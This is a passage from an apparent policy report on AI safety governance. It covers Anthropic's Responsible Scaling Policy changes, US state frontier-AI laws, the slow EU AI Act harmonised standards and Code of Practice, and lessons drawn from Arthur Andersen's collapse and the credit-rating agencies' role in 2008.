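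Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

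In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and a Risk Report every three to six months. It also lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt, but doesn't promise to adopt all of them on its own. It still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if every competitor with a similar model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse.

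Suppose three developers are equally advanced, and two have adopted these terms while the third has weak safeguards. Because nobody has a clear lead and one competitor is careless, neither of the first two has promised to wait. This is a common-cause failure in the sense described earlier, since one rival releases both developers from their promises at once. Adding more developers with the same terms would not help. Anthropic has since added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision entirely to the company.

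In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on its own judgment of which arguments were reasonable. He also complained that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. A change in May 2025 gives this complaint some support. Anthropic was about to use ASL-3 for the first time when it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people whom ASL-3 security had to stop. It explained that a novice was more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the model than by obtaining stolen weights. That may well be right, but revising the requirement just before meeting it was likely to raise suspicion.

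METR's original proposal also let developers continue in an emergency. According to Painter, a developer could do so if it thought the risk from AI was already intolerable and that stopping would make it worse, provided it notified the authorities, called for government intervention and told its staff and the public. Anthropic keeps part of this approach. When it justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risk from rivals, it must describe those rivals and its own efforts to get regulation, and its board and an oversight trust must approve the report. But METR intended an exception to a general promise to stop, which Anthropic no longer makes.

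SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping the commitment. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. It said at the time that the law would ensure developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly", and it did publish a long explanation when it dropped this one. But the duties to follow a framework and to justify changes seem to apply only to the compliance document, so a developer can keep its more ambitious promises in a voluntary document and drop them freely. The law still prohibits a developer from making materially false statements in either document about how it manages catastrophic risk.

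### A fixed form with changing contents

The Responsible Scaling Policy had changed considerably even before version 3.0.

| Version | Date | Selected changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First edition |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced tests named in advance with a general argument that a model is far from the threshold; allowed up to six months between full assessments instead of three |
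| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before reaching it |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Removed sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Ended the general promise to pause; added roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the oversight trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
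| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefined the threshold for automated AI research; limited access to fully unredacted Risk Reports to a group of at least 200 employees |

Companies and lawmakers have settled on the form, a published framework with thresholds and safeguards, but its contents keep changing. This isn't lock-in by Liebowitz and Margolis's test, which requires a better alternative that users know about and would gain from adopting together. Nobody has identified one. The obvious candidate is a law that sets the thresholds itself, but Anthropic, with full access to its own models, could not tell whether they had crossed thresholds it had written, and legislators would hardly have done better. The form is still becoming harder to abandon, because two states now require it, companies have hired staff to run it, and another state that copies California's text spares developers from learning a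 new system.

Companies have already avoided one mistake because they could revise their frameworks. Early frameworks emphasized autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to spread across the internet and support itself financially, perhaps through fraud. In 2024 Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require ASL-3 safeguards, and made the threshold a checkpoint for further testing. Painter also came to worry more about models that automate AI research, which early frameworks had left out. If legislators had written the 2023 thresholds into law, developers might now be spending money on the wrong danger while they waited for an amendment. American reactor developers had a similar experience with Part 50.

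The same freedom lets a developer decide how high to set a threshold, as Anthropic did for automated research. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also crosses it if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, training computation triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

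In July Anthropic specified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools had greatly sped up research but other obstacles kept overall progress steady. For example, if AI tools doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, AI would be doing a great deal of the work but the threshold would remain uncrossed. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady trend might simply continue. The definition determines when the two remaining promises to delay apply and when outsiders must review a heavily redacted Risk Report. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, without needing agreement from anyone outside the company's own governance.

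A flexible framework is therefore a strength while people are still learning which dangers matter, as Collingridge's advice about correctable decisions suggests. The American laws would be stronger if they also made it harder to loosen a framework than to tighten one. At present a developer may do either on the same terms and has up to 30 days to publish its reasons.

### Borrowed authority and the case for codifying

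Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that companies gain undeserved authority by presenting their own evaluations as if they were standards. A technical standard in the usual sense is an agreement among experts, often reached through a recognised body with rules about who takes part and how to handle objections. In other industries, evaluators then check products against that standard. In AI, a developer often writes the test before there is an agreed standard, and the public treats the result as though there were one.

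Abdu and Jacobs argue that the confusion helps companies in several ways. A numerical score looks neutral even though somebody had to decide whose safety to measure. A developer that creates a test for child safety or election misinformation can appear expert in those subjects, which are social and political as well as technical. Because there is no agreement on which tests are appropriate, a developer can pick the ones that suit it.

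New York's legislature described the frameworks that major developers already published as "an industry best practice". It made disclosure compulsory because some developers were not providing consistent and sufficient information. Both states also require developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If those practices come mostly from the same few companies, the companies are partly measuring themselves against what they already do.

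Anthropic presented this continuity as an advantage when it endorsed SB 53, which it said would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. The main benefit was speed. Anthropic published its compliance framework before the law took effect, whereas the NRC needed almost twenty years to write a new licensing route for reactors. A law that required unfamiliar tests from a new agency might not have passed after the veto of SB 1047, and would probably have taken years to produce results.

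Supporters can also argue that only the developers knew enough to write the rules. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) point out that people with the deepest technical knowledge often have interests that differ from the public's, while those best placed to represent the public often lack that knowledge. They warn against rejecting a workable arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. But they defend voluntary standards that many kinds of participants develop in an open process, and they accept that industry can capture even those. Their argument gives only limited support to a framework that one company writes and revises for itself.

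Organisations other than the developers also had expertise. METR, a nonprofit, worked out the original idea, and RAND's security levels shaped many of the companies' security requirements. Only the developers had full access to their models and detailed knowledge of their own defences. That is a good reason to let them write the first draft, but a weaker reason to give them the final say.

Abdu and Jacobs want agreed standards to come before evaluations, with the public represented in writing them. In 2023 this would have meant either a long wait or an early consensus, quite possibly one built around autonomous replication, so the case for codifying existing practice is stronger on that point. Their objection about authority still holds, because legal force makes a framework look more official than its contents deserve.

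Publishing frameworks and test results at least gives outsiders something to check, but Painter worried that companies would release detailed evaluations that nobody with the right expertise read closely. He cited his colleague Luca Righetti's review of OpenAI's biological tests as the kind of work he wanted more of. A reviewer can ask, for instance, whether a company kept giving its model harder tasks until it failed or merely explored what it could do. Only the first approach supports a claim that the model is not dangerous. Anthropic is treating outside review of its Risk Reports as an experiment because, it says, "there are no well-established organizations or procedures" for it. A legal duty to hire auditors would give such organisations paying customers. From 2028, New York's new AI office must also publish an annual report with any changes it recommends to the law, which could include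 minimum contents for frameworks.

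## European technical standards for the AI Act

California lets each large developer fill in the details of its own safety framework. The European Union asked private standards bodies to fill in the details of its rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those for hiring, education and law enforcement. It took this arrangement from its rules for ordinary products such as toys and lifts. The AI standards were due in April 2025, but the first one arrived in October 2026, after legislators had postponed the duties that depended on the standards.

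### How a harmonised standard works

Since the 1980s, EU product laws have stated general requirements and left the technical details to standards bodies. For example, a law can require that a toy not choke a small child, and a standard then specifies what size of part is too small and how to measure it. Two private associations write the standards for AI: CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, which covers electrical technology. The European Commission asks them for a standard and assesses the result. If the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard.

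Firms don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but if a firm does, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A firm that doesn't follow the standard has to show by other means that its system reaches, for example, the "appropriate level of accuracy" in Article 15 of the AI Act, and it can't be sure in advance what an authority will accept.

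The presumption of conformity makes a standard more valuable as more companies use it, an effect that AI standards would otherwise mostly lack. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, point out that AI companies, unlike railways, have little need for their systems to fit together. A company therefore gains little technically from using the same standard as its rivals, but it gains a good deal if that standard satisfies the law in 27 countries, and more once auditors and customers have learned to work with it. A harmonised standard is still easier to change than a number in a statute, because the standards bodies can revise it, or the Commission can withdraw its reference, without amending the Act.

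### Missed deadlines and a postponed law

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It set a deadline of April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first deadline allowed 23 months. ISO, the best-known international standards body, takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop a standard, so the timetable would have been tight even for a familiar technology.

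The Commission announced the first harmonised standard, EN 18286, on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported. It covers quality management, meaning the internal procedures that a provider uses to design, test, document and monitor its systems. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who follow the standard will be presumed to comply with Article 17, the Act's quality management requirement. The other standards were all still in development that month, so providers could not yet get a similar presumption about the accuracy or security of their products.

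*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had meanwhile changed the timetable. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun. It postponed the duties for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In the preamble, legislators blamed late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures, which together had made compliance more burdensome than they expected.

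The postponement will affect some systems well beyond 2027. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the Act covers a high-risk system that is already in service on the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment system that an employer adopts in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Many AI products change often enough to lose this exemption, but the exemption gives their makers a reason to avoid large changes or to describe them as small.

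The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements for products where another EU law already gives equal protection. This spares manufacturers duplicate work but removes some of the overlap that Landau valued.

The new starting dates are fixed, so the duties will begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready, which puts some pressure on their drafters. However, legislators have already moved the original dates, which were also fixed.

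### Complying without a standard

The Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, as a backup to standards. Under Article 41 as passed in 2024, it can do so if standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and if no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable time. Providers of high-risk systems that follow the specifications would get the same presumption of conformity as with a harmonised standard. The power also covers general-purpose models, but the Commission would first have to request a standard for them, which it has not done.

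CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines, yet the Commission does not appear to have adopted common specifications for AI. It proposed postponing the duties instead. It does not seem to oppose common specifications in general, since legislators were working in early 2026 on a separate bill about their use in other product laws, including those on machinery and batteries. The European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications (Omnibus IV)* (2026) summarises that bill.

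Whether this backup would have worked depends on why the standards were late. If the main obstacle was getting national delegations to agree, a small team of officials and engineers might have finished sooner. If nobody yet knows how to measure the robustness of a modern AI system well, the officials would have faced the same problem. The backup would then have failed the fourth condition for re-routing, that an alternative must not share the original fault. Both explanations are probably partly true, and their weight may differ by subject.

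A firm can also prove compliance by its own methods. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider assesses its own system, a procedure called internal control. Under Article 43 as passed in 2024, makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national government has approved to assess products. Without standards, all these makers would need a notified body, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* notes that several countries were also late in designating those. In August 2026, the makers would therefore have faced a shortage of both standards and notified bodies.

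No provider has had to use either procedure for the AI Act yet, because the high-risk duties have not begun. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, manufacturers cannot take a product out of the high-risk class by applying harmonised standards and assessing the product themselves (Mondaq, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*). Some manufacturers had hoped they could.

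### The Code of Practice

The AI Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which the Council and the Parliament added to the Commission's 2021 proposal during negotiations. By October 2026, the Commission had still not requested any standards for this chapter. It instead points developers to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Any provider of a general-purpose model can sign the code. Its safety and security chapter is for providers whose models pose systemic risk, which the EU presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

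The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the alternative to technical standards that companies have used most. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral all signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that has not signed must show the Commission by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

Signing the Code gives companies weaker legal protection than following a harmonised standard. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission presents the Code as a comparable tool for compliance, but only harmonised standards bring the presumption of conformity. Companies that sign therefore face more uncertainty, and the Commission keeps more freedom to decide that their methods are no longer good enough.

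The Code requires developers of the riskiest models to write safety frameworks like those companies had already introduced voluntarily. The Commission has started to spell out what the Code's general phrases mean. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital policy department, interprets a commitment on who handles risk within a company. Companies must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring risk management, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The report compares these responsibilities with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns them into a checklist. Officials can revise such a checklist far more quickly than CEN can revise a standard.

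### Should standards bodies write rules for the newest models?

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people about what standards bodies can usefully do for advanced AI, using fairness in large language models as a test case. Some wrote standards, some worked for rival organisations such as industry consortia, and others used standards in companies or governments. The researchers wanted this variety because people who write standards have an interest in seeing more of them. They relied on interviews because there is little public data on who drafts standards and none on who adopts them.

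The interviewees respected the procedures of standards bodies but said the process was slow and hard to join. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with it. Another said that large technology companies pay experts to work 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five hours. Efforts to include more people had also slowed the work, since new members reopened questions that others had nearly settled. Some questions had no purely technical answer. For example, one interviewee said that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for fair hiring would be illegal to apply in Britain.

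Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should write rules for "trailing-edge" matters, where good practice is well established, and concentrate on management and procedures. They would leave "leading-edge" matters, such as how to test the newest models, to faster organisations, including government AI safety institutes and MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks. A standard could then require a company to test its model, and a separate specification that is easier to replace could describe the test.

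Roberts and Ziosi considered letting the newer organisations take over completely, as happened with the internet. But they argued that internet companies needed common protocols for their products to work at all, whereas few companies gain from a common safety standard unless governments or customers press them to adopt one. Standards bodies already have relationships with governments and established certification schemes that can supply this pressure. Roberts and Ziosi also doubted that faster procedures would solve the problem, because shortcuts could weaken the consensus that gives standards their authority, and the work would still take longer than at a consortium.

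The history of SWE-bench Verified supports their advice on testing. If a standards body had started an 18-month process to write that benchmark into a standard when it was released in August 2024, the process would have ended in February 2026, the month OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. The first European AI standard also fits the pattern, since it covers management procedures, though one standard is weak evidence. Fairness may be an unusually hard case, because people disagree about what is fair as well as how to measure it. Far fewer people dispute that a model should refuse to help build a biological weapon, so a standard for that might be easier to agree on, but its tests could go out of date just as quickly.

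### Company practice as the default

If standards bodies wait for a question to be settled, companies may decide it themselves. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, but no European standards body has been asked to write the protocols. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that the Act leaves providers to define evaluation themselves while evaluation methods are still disputed.

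Each company meanwhile trains staff in its own methods, builds software around them and collects results to compare with those of later models. A standards body that looks for established practice in 2029 will find these companies' methods. European standards could then come to fit company tests, much as American licensing rules came to fit light-water reactors. The partners that Roberts and Ziosi recommend, consortia and safety institutes, would only partly prevent this because, they say, these groups work more closely with AI companies than traditional standards bodies do.

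This is a drawback of waiting, but an early standard would probably not have avoided it. Large technology companies already have the most people in the drafting process, so a standard written in 2024 would likely have reflected their methods too, and the presumption of conformity would have given those methods legal weight. Leaving testing details to replaceable specifications still seems better, provided people outside the companies write a good share of them. Government institutes have the skills to do this, although Roberts and Ziosi found that their links with standards bodies were weak.

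It would also help if outsiders could see how the standards are drafted. In May 2026, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had an open inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency and accountability in the development of AI standards. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* mentions a second inquiry into possible gaps between the Act and the Code of Practice, including on the reporting of energy use. In November, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request to the Commission for more openness about the standards.

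### When paperwork is enough

Even a finished standard may do little good if companies can satisfy it with documents alone. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models how this could happen. The model measures the cost to a business customer of switching AI suppliers, but not the cost of leaving a standard.

A supplier needs a minimum level of documentation to sell its system, and a standard could set that minimum. The supplier then decides how much to spend on making the system safer, and the customer decides how closely to monitor it. Monitoring is worth the effort only if evidence of a fault helps the customer win compensation or credibly threaten to leave, so a customer that cannot easily leave monitors less. Regulators then receive less evidence and impose fewer penalties, which gives the supplier less reason to spend on safety, even though its documentation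 looks the same.

In their worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the supplier does nothing and 0.6 − *e* if it reduces the risk by *e*. Two equations determine the outcome:

*e* = 1 − exp(−0.2 − *m*) / (1 + *m*) + Δ

*m* = (0.6 − *e*) × exp(−0.2 − *m*) / (1 + *s*)

Here *m* is the customer's monitoring, *s* is the switching cost, Δ is the supplier's added exposure to penalties from independent audits, and 0.2 is the required level of documentation. If *e* reaches 0.6, harm and monitoring both fall to zero.

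| Switching cost (*s*) | Independent audits (Δ) | Monitoring (*m*) | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Burnat and Davidson report the results for *s* = 9 and *s* = 1 without audits, and for the last case, which they call "combined reform". The other two results come from solving their equations with different values. Removing switching costs completely still leaves a 21 per cent chance of harm. A modest amount of auditing lowers the chance slightly more, even when customers are firmly tied to their supplier. The name "combined reform" is a little misleading, because in this example audits alone eliminate the harm once Δ reaches about 0.42, whatever the switching cost.

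The algebra is correct, but some of the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Suppliers in the model never document more than the minimum because customers never reward them for it, whereas a real hospital or bank might pay more for a system it could inspect. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration and do not claim to estimate the effect of any actual policy. The model is most useful for showing that customers can act as an extra check on AI companies, and that high switching costs can weaken this check even if the law stays the same.

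For high-risk systems, combining a harmonised standard with internal control mostly produces evidence that the provider controls. Burnat and Davidson see more promise in the AI Office's power to demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them itself, which comes closer to an independent audit. They also warn that audits can become a formality when auditors and the companies they examine both benefit from looking rigorous. Such an auditor would add very little to Δ.

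## Financial auditors and credit-rating agencies after their failures

Companies usually pay the auditors who check their accounts and the credit-rating agencies that grade their debts, and they did so long before AI developers began paying outsiders to assess them. Both industries failed publicly early this century. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients found new auditors within months. The three largest rating agencies gave top grades to mortgage investments that went bad in the 2008 financial crisis, yet at the end of 2023 they still accounted for 94 per cent of all ratings from agencies registered in the United States.

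### How Andersen collapsed

A company's managers draw up its accounts and usually want the figures to look good. American law therefore requires companies that sell securities to the public to hire an independent accountant. The auditor can't check every transaction, so it tests samples, confirms balances with banks, counts inventory and judges whether the managers have followed the accounting rules. It signs an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly. Investors rely on this opinion because they can't inspect the company's books themselves.

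Andersen had signed off on the accounts of Enron, a Houston energy company that hid debts and losses in partnerships, some run by its own finance chief. Enron admitted in November 2001 that it had overstated its profits for years, and went bankrupt in December. Andersen employees had shredded Enron documents that autumn as investigators closed in. On 7 March 2002, a federal grand jury indicted the whole firm for obstructing justice.

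Andersen was then auditing about 2,400 American public companies and had worldwide revenue of more than $9 billion, according to GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by the investigative office of the US Congress. Many clients left before the trial, because a convicted firm would lose the right to audit public companies and investors already doubted accounts with Andersen's name on them. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in May 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

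### Where the clients went

GAO traced 1,085 public companies that left Andersen for another auditor between October 2001 and December 2002.

| Client's total assets | Clients traced | Moved to one of the four largest firms | Moved to a smaller firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $5 billion | 86 | 85 | 1 |
| $1 billion to $5 billion | 185 | 180 | 5 |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 116 | 111 | 5 |
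| $100 million to $500 million | 317 | 291 | 26 |
| Less than $100 million | 381 | 271 | 110 |
| Total | 1,085 | 938 | 147 |

Ernst & Young took 286 of these clients, KPMG 272, Deloitte & Touche 221 and PricewaterhouseCoopers 159. Only one of the very largest, the telecoms company Global Crossing, chose a smaller firm. The 1,085 clients are fewer than half of those Andersen had when it was indicted, so the percentages for all its clients may have been somewhat different.

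In a GAO survey of the 1,000 biggest American companies by revenue, 81 per cent of respondents said that identifying candidates for a new auditor would be easy, but 92 per cent said that the transition would be difficult. A new auditor has to learn how the business works, where its records are and which figures depend on judgement.

Andersen's staff made the transition easier. *Competition for Andersen's Clients* (Kohlbeck, Mayhew and colleagues, 2008) examines how the four remaining firms took over some of its American offices. Of the 34 former Andersen clients that answered GAO's survey, half had followed the partner in charge of their audit to that partner's new firm. This kept much of the partner's knowledge of the company, though it could also have carried over any bad habits.

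Accountancy Age's *The impact of another Andersen* describes a study which found that clients who stayed with their Andersen office after a rival bought it paid significantly higher fees. Where rivals considered the local Andersen office too risky to buy, they cut their prices sharply to win its clients. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, allowed clients that could not get a finished audit to file unaudited accounts first and audited ones later.

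### Four firms, and the case of KPMG

Andersen's clients were able to find new auditors in 2002 partly because four firms of comparable size were ready to take over. Mergers had already reduced the number of such firms from eight in the 1980s to five, and Andersen's collapse left four. A company that then lost its auditor would have only three to choose from, and often fewer, because new independence rules barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. If the company bought such services from one of the three, it would have two realistic candidates.

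Large companies did not turn to smaller accounting firms. In GAO's 2003 survey, 88 per cent of them said they would not consider one, mostly because they doubted its technical knowledge, capacity or reputation. Some also felt bound by their lenders or boards. GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) found that the four largest firms audited 98 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion in 2006, the same share as in 2002. Most smaller firms had no interest in such clients. Among companies with revenue below $100 million, whose audits needed fewer people and less international reach, the four firms' share fell from 44 to 22 per cent over the same period.

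Many commentators believe that this concentration saved KPMG. In 2005 the firm admitted criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters that helped wealthy clients evade about $2.5 billion in tax. Prosecutors charged it but agreed to drop the case if it paid $456 million, accepted an outside monitor and met other conditions. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said that convicting an organisation could harm innocent workers and even the national economy.

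His remark fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. Justice Department guidance had told prosecutors to consider harm to innocent people since 1999, and they were making similar agreements with companies that had plenty of competitors. KPMG had also cooperated and removed senior people. Andersen's collapse had shown that an indictment could destroy an accounting firm before any trial, which would have worried prosecutors even if ten large firms had remained. The collapse looked even worse after the Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction, three months before the KPMG agreement.

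Market concentration was probably one of several considerations in the KPMG case, since the firm's loss would have forced well over a thousand public companies to find new auditors among the three other large firms. GAO concluded in 2008 that losing another large firm would further reduce large companies' choices and might raise fees, but it saw no compelling need for immediate action. Regulators can't credibly threaten to close an evaluator they can't replace, but milder penalties remain available, including fines, monitors and charges against individuals. Prosecutors did charge several former KPMG partners.

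### How American rules gave ratings legal force

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. S&P's grades run from AAA for the safest debts to D for debts in default. John Moody published grades for railway bonds in 1909 and sold them to investors, who could choose whether to use them.

In 1975 the SEC revised its rule on how much capital brokers must hold in case their investments lose value. Brokers could hold less against a bond with a high rating, but only if the rating came from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". The SEC did not define this term, and its staff gave the status to S&P, Moody's and Fitch. Other regulators and Congress then used the category in rules for banks, insurers and investment funds. Each new rule made a recognised agency's ratings more useful to borrowers, which is another case of increasing returns. The SEC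 recognised only four more agencies over the next 25 years, and by the end of 2000 mergers had reduced the total to three again.

Congress tried to open the market to new agencies with the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, which set out a formal procedure for registering them. The Act came too late to affect the ratings that mattered most in the crisis.

### What the agencies got wrong

Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into pools and sold investors claims on the repayments. They divided each pool into layers, and the top layer lost money only after losses had used up the layers below. To rate the top layer, an agency therefore had to estimate the chance that many loans would default together.

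Suppose a pool contains 100 equal loans, each with a 5 per cent chance of default, and the top layer loses money if more than 20 default. If the loans fail independently, the chance of such a loss is about 1 in 50 million. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that house prices fall nationally. Each loan has a 32 per cent chance of default if they fall and a 2 per cent chance if they don't. The average chance of default is still 5 per cent (0.1 × 32 + 0.9 × 2), but the top layer now loses money about one time in ten. The fall in house prices can cause many loans to fail together, just as a shared blind spot can cause several safety checks to fail together.

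The agencies' models allowed for some tendency of loans to fail together, but far too little. Their data came mostly from years when house prices were rising across the country, and the agencies did not check whether lenders had reported borrowers' incomes truthfully. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Report called the three agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". Egan-Jones, a smaller rival, has quoted that verdict in its publicity.

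### What changed after Dodd-Frank

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required every federal agency to review its regulations for references to credit ratings and replace them with its own standard of creditworthiness. This order to undo the capital rule came 35 years after the rule itself, and carrying it out took more than a decade. The SEC reported on its review in July 2011, according to its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* page, but it was still removing references in June 2023. Brokers may now assess a bond's risk by their own written procedures, which can take ratings into account.

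The three largest agencies have lost some market share since then. Most of the figures below come from the SEC (2025), and the 2012 figures come from Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (2012).

| Share held by S&P, Moody's and Fitch | Earlier | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All outstanding ratings | 98.8% (2007), 96% (2012) | 94.2% |
| Ratings of asset-backed securities | 91% (2012) | 67.2% |
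| Credit analysts employed | 88.6% (2014) | 80.8% |
| Revenue | 94.1% (2020) | 91.9% |

The first row hides large differences. Government bonds make up more than three-quarters of all ratings, and the three agencies issue nearly 99 per cent of those. Without government bonds, their share of the remaining ratings is about 79 per cent. In insurance, the specialist agency AM Best has more ratings outstanding than any of them. The fall in asset-backed securities, which include mortgage pools, is somewhat exaggerated because one smaller agency, DBRS, moved many of its existing ratings into that category in 2023. But there was real competition too. KBRA, an agency founded after the crisis, rated 63 per cent by value of the new American commercial mortgage securities issued that year without government backing. S&P rated 38 per cent. (Several agencies often rate the same deal.)

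The market for corporate bond ratings has hardly changed. Sibthorpe, in *Finishing What Congress Started*, examined 5,588 investment-grade bonds outstanding at the end of 2024 and found that 94 per cent had an S&P rating and almost 99 per cent had a Moody's rating. He blames private rules more than public ones. Pension funds and other investors often have written mandates that accept only ratings from the largest agencies. Many funds also follow indices with the same restriction, including a family of indices that S&P owns. A company that chose a smaller agency would shut itself out of those funds, so it pays for the ratings that investors ask for. Investors have little reason to change their mandates while almost every bond has a rating from a large agency.

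Sibthorpe works for DBRS, which would gain from the reforms he wants, and he doesn't show that smaller agencies predict defaults better. Without that evidence, his case doesn't meet Liebowitz and Margolis's definition of lock-in. He proposes that the SEC publish a comparison of how each agency's ratings have performed, which could provide the evidence. He says regulators in Britain, Canada, Australia and the European Union already publish such comparisons.

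Dodd-Frank shows that a test may stay in use after it is removed from the law. Regulators can delete their own references to credit ratings, but by then banks and funds have copied the ratings requirements into thousands of private contracts. Similarly, if insurers and large customers began to require a particular AI evaluation because a statute named it, their contracts would still require it after the statute was repealed.

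### Why auditors' clients moved and ratings users stayed

The four conditions for re-routing account for much of the difference.

| Condition | Andersen's clients in 2002 | Users of mortgage ratings in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| An alternative exists and has staff | Four large firms, which also hired Andersen's people | A few small agencies with far fewer analysts |
| It has access | A new auditor sees the books once the client hires it | Issuers shared loan data mainly with the agencies they paid |
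| It has authority or acceptance | Other firms could lawfully sign, and investors trusted the largest four | Smaller agencies had begun to register, but many investors' mandates excluded them |
| It does not share the fault | The four had not shredded Enron's documents, but their clients also paid them | All three large agencies had made the same mistake |

Switching from Moody's to S&P in 2008 would have done little for investors, because both agencies had underestimated the same risk. Investors who wanted a sound second opinion needed an agency with different methods, and those agencies were small.

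The indictment also solved a coordination problem for Andersen's clients, since all of them had to leave and each knew the others were leaving too. A company that left S&P or Moody's could not count on others doing the same, because no court or regulator had put either agency out of business. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims over its mortgage ratings, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017, but both kept their customers.

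### When the evaluated party pays

Auditors and credit-rating agencies both earned their income from the companies they evaluated, and changing firms could not cure this fault. An evaluator paid this way has a reason to be lenient, because a disappointed client can take its business elsewhere. The client does not have to ask for a favourable result, because an evaluator that wants to keep the contract can work out what would please it.

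Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, slightly more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. The total was only about 0.6 per cent of Andersen's annual revenue, but partners in the Houston office made many of the decisions about Enron, and their careers depended heavily on keeping it as a client. The small share of revenue partly supports defenders of the arrangement, who argue that no sensible firm would risk its reputation for one client. But a firm's reputation protects the public only if the firm can control employees who have more to gain from one client than from the firm's good name.

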